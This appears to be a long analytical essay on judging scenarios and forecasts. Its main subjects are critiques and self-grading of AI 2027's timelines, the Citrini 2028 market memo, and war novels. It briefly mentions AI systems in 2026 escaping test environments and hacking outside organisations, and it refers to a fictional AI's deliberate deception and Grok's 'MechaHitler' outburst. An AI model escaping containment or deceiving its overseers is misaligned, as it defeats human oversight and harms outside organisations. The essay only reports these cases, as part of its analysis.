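Critics have attacked both AI 2027's notes and its timelines model. Davies claims in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that contain no evidence for its predictions. A commenter on that post thought the problems raised in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) were much more worrying. Titotal, a computational physicist, went through the timelines supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code.

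The model starts from "time horizons", a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters each chose a horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder and estimated when AI would reach it. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

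The simulations started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, which first doubled after 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months.

Those intervals get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited period. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the first n doublings take

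T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/α. With the model's central values, that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so in the model the AI can do tasks of any length after 3.75 years. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out any further boost from AI systems helping with research.

| Years from the start | Doubling time stays the same | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
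|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 3.75 | 256 hours | infinite |

The two columns are close for the first year, when there would be data to distinguish them, but far apart by the third. AI reaches Lifland's bar of ten working years after about 6.1 years on the steady curve and about 3.1 years on the accelerating curve.

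The time the curve takes to reach infinity doesn't depend on where it starts. As titotal points out, the horizon could begin at a nanosecond and the bar could be a trillion years, and the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the actual simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, so the starting point had some effect, but the most likely date was determined by the shape of the curve.

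He accepts that a curve that eventually reaches infinity can still be a decent approximation for a few years, but he thinks a choice this odd needs strong evidence, and he found little. One of the supplement's arguments was that AI companies now release their models sooner after training. He showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against the curve. Another was that AI systems should eventually have infinite time horizons, a claim its authors weren't willing to endorse themselves. The supplement also pointed to faster progress in 2024 and 2025, but that could equally be a one-off jump or a move to a faster steady rate.

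### How much the answer depends on assumptions

METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a story about which data points to trust, though he endorses none of them. Their arrival dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

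The original model also fixed the reduction at 10%, although this was one of the numbers that affected the result most. The simulation drew many of its other numbers at random from a range to represent uncertainty. Lifland's update gave the reduction a range too.

Even the alternative curve that the supplement calls "exponential" accelerates, because the model adds a separate speed-up as AI begins to help with research. When titotal projected that speed-up backwards in time, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated in the supplement that AI tools had sped up progress by 3–30%.

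The forecasters preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps", which was supposed to start from the date when AI would reach top human performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code never used it. The forecasters entered their own dates instead. At first, titotal called the write-up false on this point, but he later found the forecasters' dates in a table he had missed and apologised. He still thinks most readers would have assumed the forecast used the curve.

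His most awkward finding was about a graph in *AI 2027*, in a box on why its authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve. Its latest data point was wrong, at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest points were missing. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The worst problem was that the model had not produced the curve. Lifland said the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. Yet Scott Alexander had shared a version of the graph online as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that a new AI system's result was consistent with it.

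### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found. Lifland had also rerun the model and picked out the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. These simulations didn't look much like the published graph, and Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for that. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

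Lifland and his colleagues still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Their reply first said that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later edited it to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

The main remaining dispute is over what a forecaster should do with hardly any data. titotal wants a model to be well justified in theory or to fit past evidence well before anyone bases decisions on it. Lifland thinks that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is worse than guessing, and that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve if they have good reasons to distrust it. He calls the model the "least bad" one available and challenges critics to produce a better one. titotal declined because he expected his own to be shaky too.

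They also disagreed about the curve itself. Lifland thinks a time horizon should get easier to double once it is very long, because someone who can manage a hundred-year project probably doesn't need many new skills to manage a thousand-year one. titotal replied that, on the authors' central numbers, AI's time horizon would grow from a thousand years to ten thousand in about five weeks, and he could see nothing that would cause such a leap. The model counts the help from AI researchers separately, so that can't explain it.

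Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but finds that in several places he demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and describes its own author's earlier experiment with the forecast's code. He had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed quite how strange it was.

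titotal is right about the curve and the graph, and Lifland is right that a simple trend line contains a guess as well, namely that nothing will change. But if the authors chose so much by judgement, the model can't be independent support for their judgement. One commenter made the best case for it, which is that the modelling was a check that the authors' view of the world didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. That is a respectable use for a model, but a weaker one than many readers would infer from five research supplements.

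Lifland more or less admitted this problem. He said the supplement doesn't prominently explain that it relies on chosen numbers as well as trends, and that he might add a disclaimer. He hesitated because he feared a disclaimer would lead people outside his community to dismiss the forecast as useless, though he wondered whether this reason was just a rationalisation. An analyst working under Directive 203 wouldn't have this choice, because readers are entitled to know what a judgement depends on, even if they then think less of it.

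### A memo from June 2028

The most dramatic example of a scenario being taken seriously came from finance. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, written with Alap Shah as if it were a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction, intended to prepare readers for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

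In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is down 38% from its October 2026 peak. This happened because AI did everything its supporters hoped. Companies replaced office workers with AI and spent part of the savings on more AI. The workers who lost their jobs or took worse ones stopped spending, so other companies sold less and cut their own staff to protect profits.

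One example shows how AI spending could keep growing in a shrinking economy. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers.

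The trouble then spreads to banks and insurers. Software companies owned by private equity firms can't repay their loans, and life insurers hold much of that debt. By mid-2028, investors are worried about the $13 trillion mortgage market because borrowers with excellent credit have lost the high salaries they borrowed against. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year.

Instead of footnotes, the memo has invented headlines attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, mixed with real facts. Private equity firms did buy Zendesk, which makes customer service software, for $10.2 billion in 2022, partly with a $5 billion loan. The memo invents a default on that loan in September 2027. The real loan makes the default seem researched, but it isn't evidence that Zendesk will default.

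Share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. It is hard to make a stronger claim, because traders sell for many reasons and don't have to give them. A fund manager who doesn't believe in a 38% crash may still sell some shares if they think other people might believe in it.

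### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Two days after the memo came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It opens with a parody of the memo that uses real figures for the current year. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the reply "systematically debunks" the scenario, but Flight's arguments vary in strength.

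The labour market shows no sign of this. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job adverts for software engineers were up 11% in a year. The share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable in St. Louis Fed survey data. This is good evidence that a crisis hadn't begun by February 2026, and it contradicts the memo's claim that the layoffs started early that year, but it can't rule out a crisis in 2027.

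Flight's most useful argument is that companies adopt technology slowly. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Even AI that improves itself might spread only as fast as corporate budgets and regulation allow. The argument is useful because it separates what AI can do from what companies do with it, and the memo's timetable holds only if both change quickly.

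Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would push up its price. When AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies will keep the person. The memo instead assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper. Settling this requires forecasting both the demand for chips and the gains in efficiency.

One objection to the memo is that national output equals total spending on that output, so output can't keep rising while total demand collapses. This is true, but the memo's scenario only partly breaks the rule. Investment in AI, which counts as demand, is booming in the early stages, and by the second quarter of 2027 real output is falling too. The objection is stronger against the phrase "Ghost GDP" than against the events in the scenario.

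If profits replace wages, shareholders will spend or invest some of those profits, and the government will tax some and can redistribute the money. Citadel Securities accepts that people spend a smaller share of income from capital than of wages, so the disagreement is about how much smaller that share is and how quickly governments would act. In the memo, governments are still considering proposals when the crisis is well advanced.

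**AI may help workers more than it replaces them.** Flight compares AI to Microsoft Office, which people once feared would replace office staff. He also recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. Keynes was right about productivity, but people chose to buy more instead of working less. The memo had already answered that earlier technologies created new jobs that only humans could do, whereas AI could do the new jobs too. Past examples are weak evidence against the memo because it predicts that AI will break the historical pattern.

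Flight concludes that a lasting slump would need near-total replacement of human labour, among several other conditions. But in the memo, the slump happens while nearly 90% of the workforce still has a job, because the losses are concentrated among high earners, who account for a very large share of consumer spending and hold big mortgages. Flight says almost nothing about this concentration in the rebuttal.

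A milder version of the memo had some support. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky brought up "Engels' pause", the period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Bank of America's research institute had also noticed that recent productivity gains were going mostly to profits. This would fit the memo's first stage, in which workers fall behind, without implying a crash.

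### What the White House said

PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports that Bloomberg soon asked Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, about the memo. Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"* reports that he described it as science fiction. Both articles are second-hand accounts of the interview.

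Even if the reports are accurate, they don't show that Yared had read the memo, which would be level 1 on the scale of influence. They do show that a senior official can have to respond to a piece of fiction even if it hasn't convinced him at all. Yared's response was about the memo's genre. An analyst would learn more from knowing which step in its chain of events he thought would fail.

### Fact-checking a film

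Governments sometimes check films for accuracy too. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), an unidentified country fires a nuclear missile at Chicago, and American interceptors fail to stop it. A character puts the interceptors' chance of success at 61%, and the defence secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss.

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon responsible for those interceptors, had written an internal memo to prepare its leaders for questions about the film. The agency reportedly wrote that the interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. Noah Oppenheim, the film's screenwriter, publicly disagreed with the agency about how reliable the interceptors are.

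The film's figure is close to the record over the whole test programme, which had many early failures, while the agency's covers only a handful of recent tests, so the two contradict each other less than they seem to. Neither measures how the system would do against a real attack without warning. As with titotal's two curves, the result depends heavily on which data points someone counts.

The agency checked the film even though the film has no footnotes. The film included a specific, embarrassing number. Citing sources makes a claim easier to check, but officials seem to check a claim when it threatens something they are responsible for.

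### Can a scenario be useful without being likely?

People also disagree more broadly about whether governments should listen to professional futurists. *The rise of the futurists*, a paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is critical of them. Defenders usually reply that scenarios are meant to broaden people's thinking, not to estimate odds.

Directive 203 gives this reply some support, because it treats imagining possible futures as a legitimate way to reduce surprise. The Istanbul experiment also supports it, if the forecasters who read about Poland were thinking of something the others had missed. Citrini Research can fairly use this defence because it said at the start that it wasn't making a prediction. *AI 2027* can use it only partly, because it claims to give its authors' best guess.

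But one vivid story can narrow people's thinking as easily as broaden it. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* copies the memo's form and opening question, starts from the same rapid progress in AI, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Someone who reads both will not learn which is likelier, but may start to ask what makes the stories diverge, such as how quickly displaced workers find other well-paid jobs, which a government economist can measure.

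Sources can justify belief in the facts they support. METR's results are good evidence that AI systems had been handling longer tasks, and the Zendesk loan is good evidence that lenders were exposed to software companies. Neither is much evidence for the events that the scenarios predict next, and an analyst should be most suspicious of the step from the sourced facts to those predictions. Publishing a model lets other people examine that step. titotal could find the wrong graph and the runaway curve within 11 weeks because AI 2027 had put its numbers and code online, and its authors could then correct some of the errors. A novelist who made an equally bad assumption about the speed of AI would probably never hear about it.

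## What can be checked once the dates pass?

Titotal criticised a model of events that mostly hadn't happened yet. By early 2026, anyone could compare the 2025 entries in *AI 2027* with what had happened that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions that February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

A footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* describes the method. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or diverging from it. If they are following it, the forecaster estimates how fast and moves the remaining dates earlier or later to match. Moving the dates only helps if the trajectory is right about most things other than speed.

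### Computing the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo separated the numerical claims from the rest. For their 15 numerical predictions, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation is an easy example. The company was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario has valuations reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so by this simple calculation it happened at roughly 0.33 times the predicted pace.

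The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, was also far too high. The best score was 72% when the authors made their forecast, and they expected 85% by mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted gain. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. The survey isn't a fully independent comparison, because the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of it, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

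The OSWorld forecast for mid-2025 came true late. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review after six months, found that no score passed 65% until October.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that any company had substantially exceeded the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but this is a very uncertain guess because AI companies keep these figures secret.

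The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on whether the prediction is taken from the April 2025 model or from the published graph, which showed a mistaken curve. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrive on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve. Since most readers saw the graph and never ran the model, 0.66 seems the fairer grade for what the public was told.

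"Uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research, has a similar problem. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Uplift did grow during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the forecasters had assumed, so their estimate for late 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

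### Sixty-five per cent of what?

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their averages ranged from 58% to 66%. They averaged first within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap is so large because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose those seven were exactly on schedule, with a multiplier of 1, and the other eight fell into four categories of two, all with a multiplier of 0.55. The average over predictions is

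(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76

and the average over categories is

(1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64

The two lines differ only in how the same results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it, which is a good reason. The choice also made their forecast look worse, so a wish to look accurate doesn't explain it. But they had already moved their own timelines later by then, and a slow pace was consistent with that change.

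A one-sentence update to the post in July 2026 put the pace at more like 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. This figure matches February's mean over individual predictions only by coincidence. The scenario's 2026 entries can't be fully graded until the year is over.

An outsider has also tried counting. The *AI 2027 Tracker* went through 53 predictions after one year and put each into one of six groups:

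| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline result is that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 27 of 31 (87%) if the 22 that were still emerging or untestable are excluded, and falls to 26% if only the confirmed ones are counted. Supporters and critics of *AI 2027* can therefore choose the figure that suits them without misquoting the table.

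### Stretching the calendar

*AI 2027*, published at the start of April 2025, places the takeoff between January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication (21/0.65) and end after about 51 months (33/0.65).

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
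| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 | 21 months |

The choice of average moves the start of the takeoff by up to 11 months. If real progress runs at 75% of the story's pace, the world in December 2026 will be about where the story is in July 2026.

Lifland and Kokotajlo think the stretched dates are still too early. They expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which should slow AI progress too, at least until AI does much of the research itself. They first tuned their newer forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the predicted takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

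That range differs slightly from both authors' own forecasts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, followed by a takeoff of about one year, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s, followed by a takeoff of about two years. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, which would shorten the takeoff. Both authors guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

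### What the authors could and couldn't mark

The AI Futures Project checked the claims without numbers in its story AI 2027 passage by passage and judged most of them on pace. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year. The group marked the story down slightly for saying that people would give these agents instructions through Slack or Teams, because it hadn't seen that happen especially often.

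*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* admits that one prediction, that a company would write down rules for its AI's behaviour, was already true when *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario's footnote had excluded cases in which users encouraged the AI, and users had partly encouraged Grok, so Lifland and Kokotajlo called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question undecided. A hostile grader would probably have marked the prediction wrong.

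The clearest qualitative error in *AI 2027* is the size of the leading company's lead. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but its authors now think the leading American company is ahead by two months at most. The difference matters because the slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain having a lead to give up, and if the real leader paused for three months, another company would be in front.

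Authors who grade their own work can be lenient without noticing. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this risk by publishing a spreadsheet with every numerical prediction and its outcome. The qualitative grades are harder to check because "seems fairly accurate" has no agreed threshold.

A commenter on the post pointed out a larger gap: forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can be graded strictly, but nobody can grade a claim that an AI was "aligned", meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong. The entries for 2025 mostly tested whether trends would continue. Many people who think an AI takeover is very unlikely also expected AI to get better at coding and OpenAI to earn more money, so these results gave little reason to prefer either side's view of 2030. In 2026, AI systems got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which is relevant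 but isn't the long, deliberate deception that *AI 2027* attributes to Agent-4.

### *What 2026 looks like*

The best evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors can see further ahead is his older scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), whose last year is now ending. It describes AI year by year from 2022. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that it took him roughly two months of half-time work.

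In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with him. Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2023 AI companies would have enough revenue to recover their training costs, which few people expected in 2021. For 2025 he predicted that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies" (now called agent frameworks), in which several AI systems call on each other and review each other's work. He also predicted that AI safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, and then argue about the confusing results. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he got a bit lucky with the exact years.

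Kokotajlo's worst miss was predicting that AI propaganda would spread so far that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would use separate versions of the internet, each with its own technology. Musk did buy Twitter, but plenty of people on the left stayed. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong, though he isn't certain because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought language models would become agents by training on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research. An AI had learned to play Diplomacy well by 2022, three years ahead of his schedule.

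In 2025 a reader scored the first three years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions:

| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect | Share totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The original table's bottom row has 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7. A commenter caught this, but then wrongly concluded that there must be 37 predictions.)

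The scorer was impressed, with good reason, because more than half of the story's predictions were completely right, and they covered events up to three years ahead. Each prediction also got a mark for difficulty, and every clear failure was on a question where Kokotajlo had gone beyond what experts already agreed on. But the scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the scorer changed several marks after showing them to Lifland.

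The graders don't always agree. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would build anything substantially bigger in 2024 than 2023's models. The 2025 scorer lists this among his three most impressive predictions, but Collier lists it among the things that didn't happen, because companies trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The prediction is harder to check than it seems because it doesn't define "substantially".

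In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander made a much stronger claim for the essay, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right". He retracted this in the next line and listed exceptions, including American limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024. A reader who remembers only the first claim will have far too much confidence in *AI 2027*.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the 2021 essay's record should make people believe *AI 2027*. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years, which makes it easier, but it predicts many more inventions. The 2021 essay only had to get from programs that predict text to agents, whereas *AI 2027* goes on to huge teams of AI workers, systems that keep learning as they work, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

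The pattern of Kokotajlo's errors is another reason for caution. The 2025 scorer had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technology more accurately than society, and the propaganda story supports this. Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on what a committee, a president and the Chinese government decide, which is the kind of thing he got wrong.

There is also a selection effect. People are still discussing this essay because it turned out well, and nobody has collected the scenarios from 2021 that turned out badly. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy to write anything down.

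### Hackett's war that didn't come

Hackett meant *The Third World War: August 1985* as a warning, not a forecast, but readers could still check parts of it. In the novel, the Soviet Union and its allies invade West Germany on 4 August, and NATO barely holds them. A Soviet nuclear missile destroys Birmingham. Britain and the United States destroy Minsk in return, and a coup in Moscow ends the war by 22 August.

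Hackett's first version was much darker. *General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War* (Michaels, 2016) reconstructs the drafts from his private papers. In an early draft, Soviet forces reach the French border in as little as four days, and NATO takes two years to return with a landing like D-Day. Retired American and West German generals warned Hackett that this would undermine public confidence in the alliance. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*World War III; A novel warning*) that he tore up 30,000 words and began again, this time asking what NATO would have to improve to survive.

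Hackett changed the outcome of the invasion because of its likely effect on readers, so nobody can treat it as his estimate of what would happen. He wrote in a letter that a cautionary tale should make children behave better and fails if it only makes them wet the bed, according to an essay by the historian Adam Seipp in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

The book's main claim is that NATO can hold if it spends more on conventional forces and may lose if it doesn't. A note at the back says that nothing will happen exactly as shown. August 1985 passed without an invasion, so nobody could find out how well NATO would have done. The peace didn't settle whether the rearmament had worked either, since Hackett's supporters could say that it had deterred the Soviet Union and his critics could say that the Soviets had never planned to attack.

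The political background was much easier to check, and it quickly went out of date. In the 1978 book, the Shah of Iran was a firm American ally, Jimmy Carter won a second term and Egypt was a Soviet client. The Iranian revolution removed the Shah within months of publication, and Carter lost the 1980 election. Hackett and his colleagues published *The Third World War: The Untold Story* in 1982. According to Time's *The Third World War*, the Shah's alliance and Carter's second term were gone from the new book and Egypt had changed sides, but the war itself was much the same.

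The Spectator (1982) described the new book as purporting to be a fuller history of the same conflict, written in 1987. A forecaster whose assumptions fail has to say so and explain what changes. Hackett could instead have his fictional historian retell the story with a different Middle East. Someone who read only the second version would have no reason to suspect that the first had assumed the Shah would still be in power.

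The military hardware dated too, though people noticed more slowly. In *Past Visions of Future Wars*, a War College podcast, the historians Seipp, Bruscino and Granieri (2020) remark that the novel has no Abrams tanks or Bradley fighting vehicles, both of which the US Army had by the real 1985. In 1980 Hackett was proud that nobody had criticised the book's technical contents. He had taken special care over them because he expected people who disliked his message to use any mistake against it.

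In hindsight, the novel can also be credited with predicting the Soviet collapse, but that ending didn't follow from Hackett's analysis of the fighting. His Soviet leaders go to war partly because they fear their state is too weak to last, and the war ends with the Soviet empire breaking up. Michaels found that every draft ended this way, whether NATO stopped the invasion or collapsed, and whether or not anyone used nuclear weapons. He warns that people who write war scenarios often work towards an ending they have already chosen. The collapse in the novel also happens six years before the real one in 1991 and results from a world war.

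Readers could still test whether the plot supported the message, and they didn't have to wait until 1985 to do it. The military historian Michael Howard, whose review Seipp quotes, thought that it didn't. NATO rearms more than Howard thought possible, and the Soviet Union attacks anyway, so the extra spending gains only a couple of weeks before somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

### *Ghost Fleet* after ten years

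In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (War on the Rocks, September 2025), Singer and Cole look back at *Ghost Fleet* a decade after it came out. They recall that when they started work in 2012, most people in American national security were planning for more counterterrorism and hoped to make China a partner. Singer and Cole expected rivalry between great powers, and perhaps war, based on Chinese military doctrine, Communist Party messaging, history and their own instincts.

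They deserve credit for predicting early that China and the United States would become rivals, but that is a small part of what happens in the novel. Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, describes the rest in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*. The Directorate has replaced the Chinese Communist Party. China sinks much of the American Pacific fleet and occupies Hawaii, which he calls outlandish. The United States wins with the help of an electromagnetic railgun, which fires shells without gunpowder, and there is almost no risk of nuclear war.

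None of this has happened, and the US Navy halted its railgun programme in 2021. But nobody can fairly count these as failures, because the novel gives no year and its authors don't claim to be predicting. The Directorate could still take over, and the Navy could go back to railguns.

A novel can include so many ideas that some are almost bound to seem far-sighted later. Besides the railgun, Jacobsen lists nine ideas in *Ghost Fleet*, including drone swarms, augmented-reality glasses, sabotaged supply chains and private space companies that take part in combat. Suppose each of the ten independently had a 20% chance of seeming far-sighted after ten years. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and on average there would be two. If readers talk about those two and forget the other eight, the authors will seem to have been right every time.

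To correct for this, someone would have to list all the claims, including the dull ones and the ones that failed. The graders of *AI 2027* could do this because much of the text consists of statements dated to a month. In a novel, it is often unclear what counts as a claim. The railgun might be a forecast about weapons or just an exciting way to end a battle, and a grader who guesses wrong judges the book unfairly.

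Jacobsen accepts that a novelist doesn't have to get everything right, but he finds "it was only fiction" an unsatisfactory excuse for serious errors when the writer is trying to shape national security policy. He would hold novelists responsible for the theories in their plots. For instance, all three novels he reviews rely on cyberattacks that work like magic, and none gives a sensible strategic reason for a war between the United States and China. These criticisms of *Ghost Fleet* are useful, but an officer could have made them when it was published.

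*White Sun War* (2023), one of the other two books, will soon allow a more ordinary test. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, set it in 2028, with Chinese robots called "beetles", autonomous aircraft flying alongside crewed ones, and quantum encryption. Jacobsen already thinks these technologies are too advanced for that year. Readers could list them now and check at the end of 2028 whether he or Ryan was right.

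## What does it cost an author to be judged wrong?

Nobody can judge Ryan's novel before 2028, and most of its readers will probably have forgotten the details by then. But a prominent critic declared *AI 2027* wrong in November 2025, more than a year before 2027 began, and a White House adviser was reportedly angry about having been misled.

### The November "postponement"

In a post on X that month, Kokotajlo agreed that AI progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that his team's forecasts had been later than 2027 when they published and were now a bit later still. He wrote that his usual answer these days was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

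This was barely news. AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median years for AGI, and Kokotajlo's bigger move had come in the summer:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
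| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When a forecast gives only a year, the project counts it as the middle of that year. By that method, Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months between April and August, which few people noticed, and by about six months between August and November.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus treated the November post as something close to a retraction. He wrote that AGI wasn't coming in 2027, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. He also claimed that the United States had built its whole national AI policy around an idea that never had sound analysis behind it.

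The claim about the decade is roughly fair, since a median around 2030 puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 a little below half. But Kokotajlo hadn't ruled out 2027. Lifland later told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. To support the claim about national policy, Marcus argues that the White House seems to take its cues from a handful of podcasts, and that those podcasts were enthusiastic about *AI 2027* and wouldn't let him reply. He cites no document or official's statement.

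Marcus also made a dated prediction in the same article. He wrote that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, so his critics can check his forecast when the term ends in January 2029.

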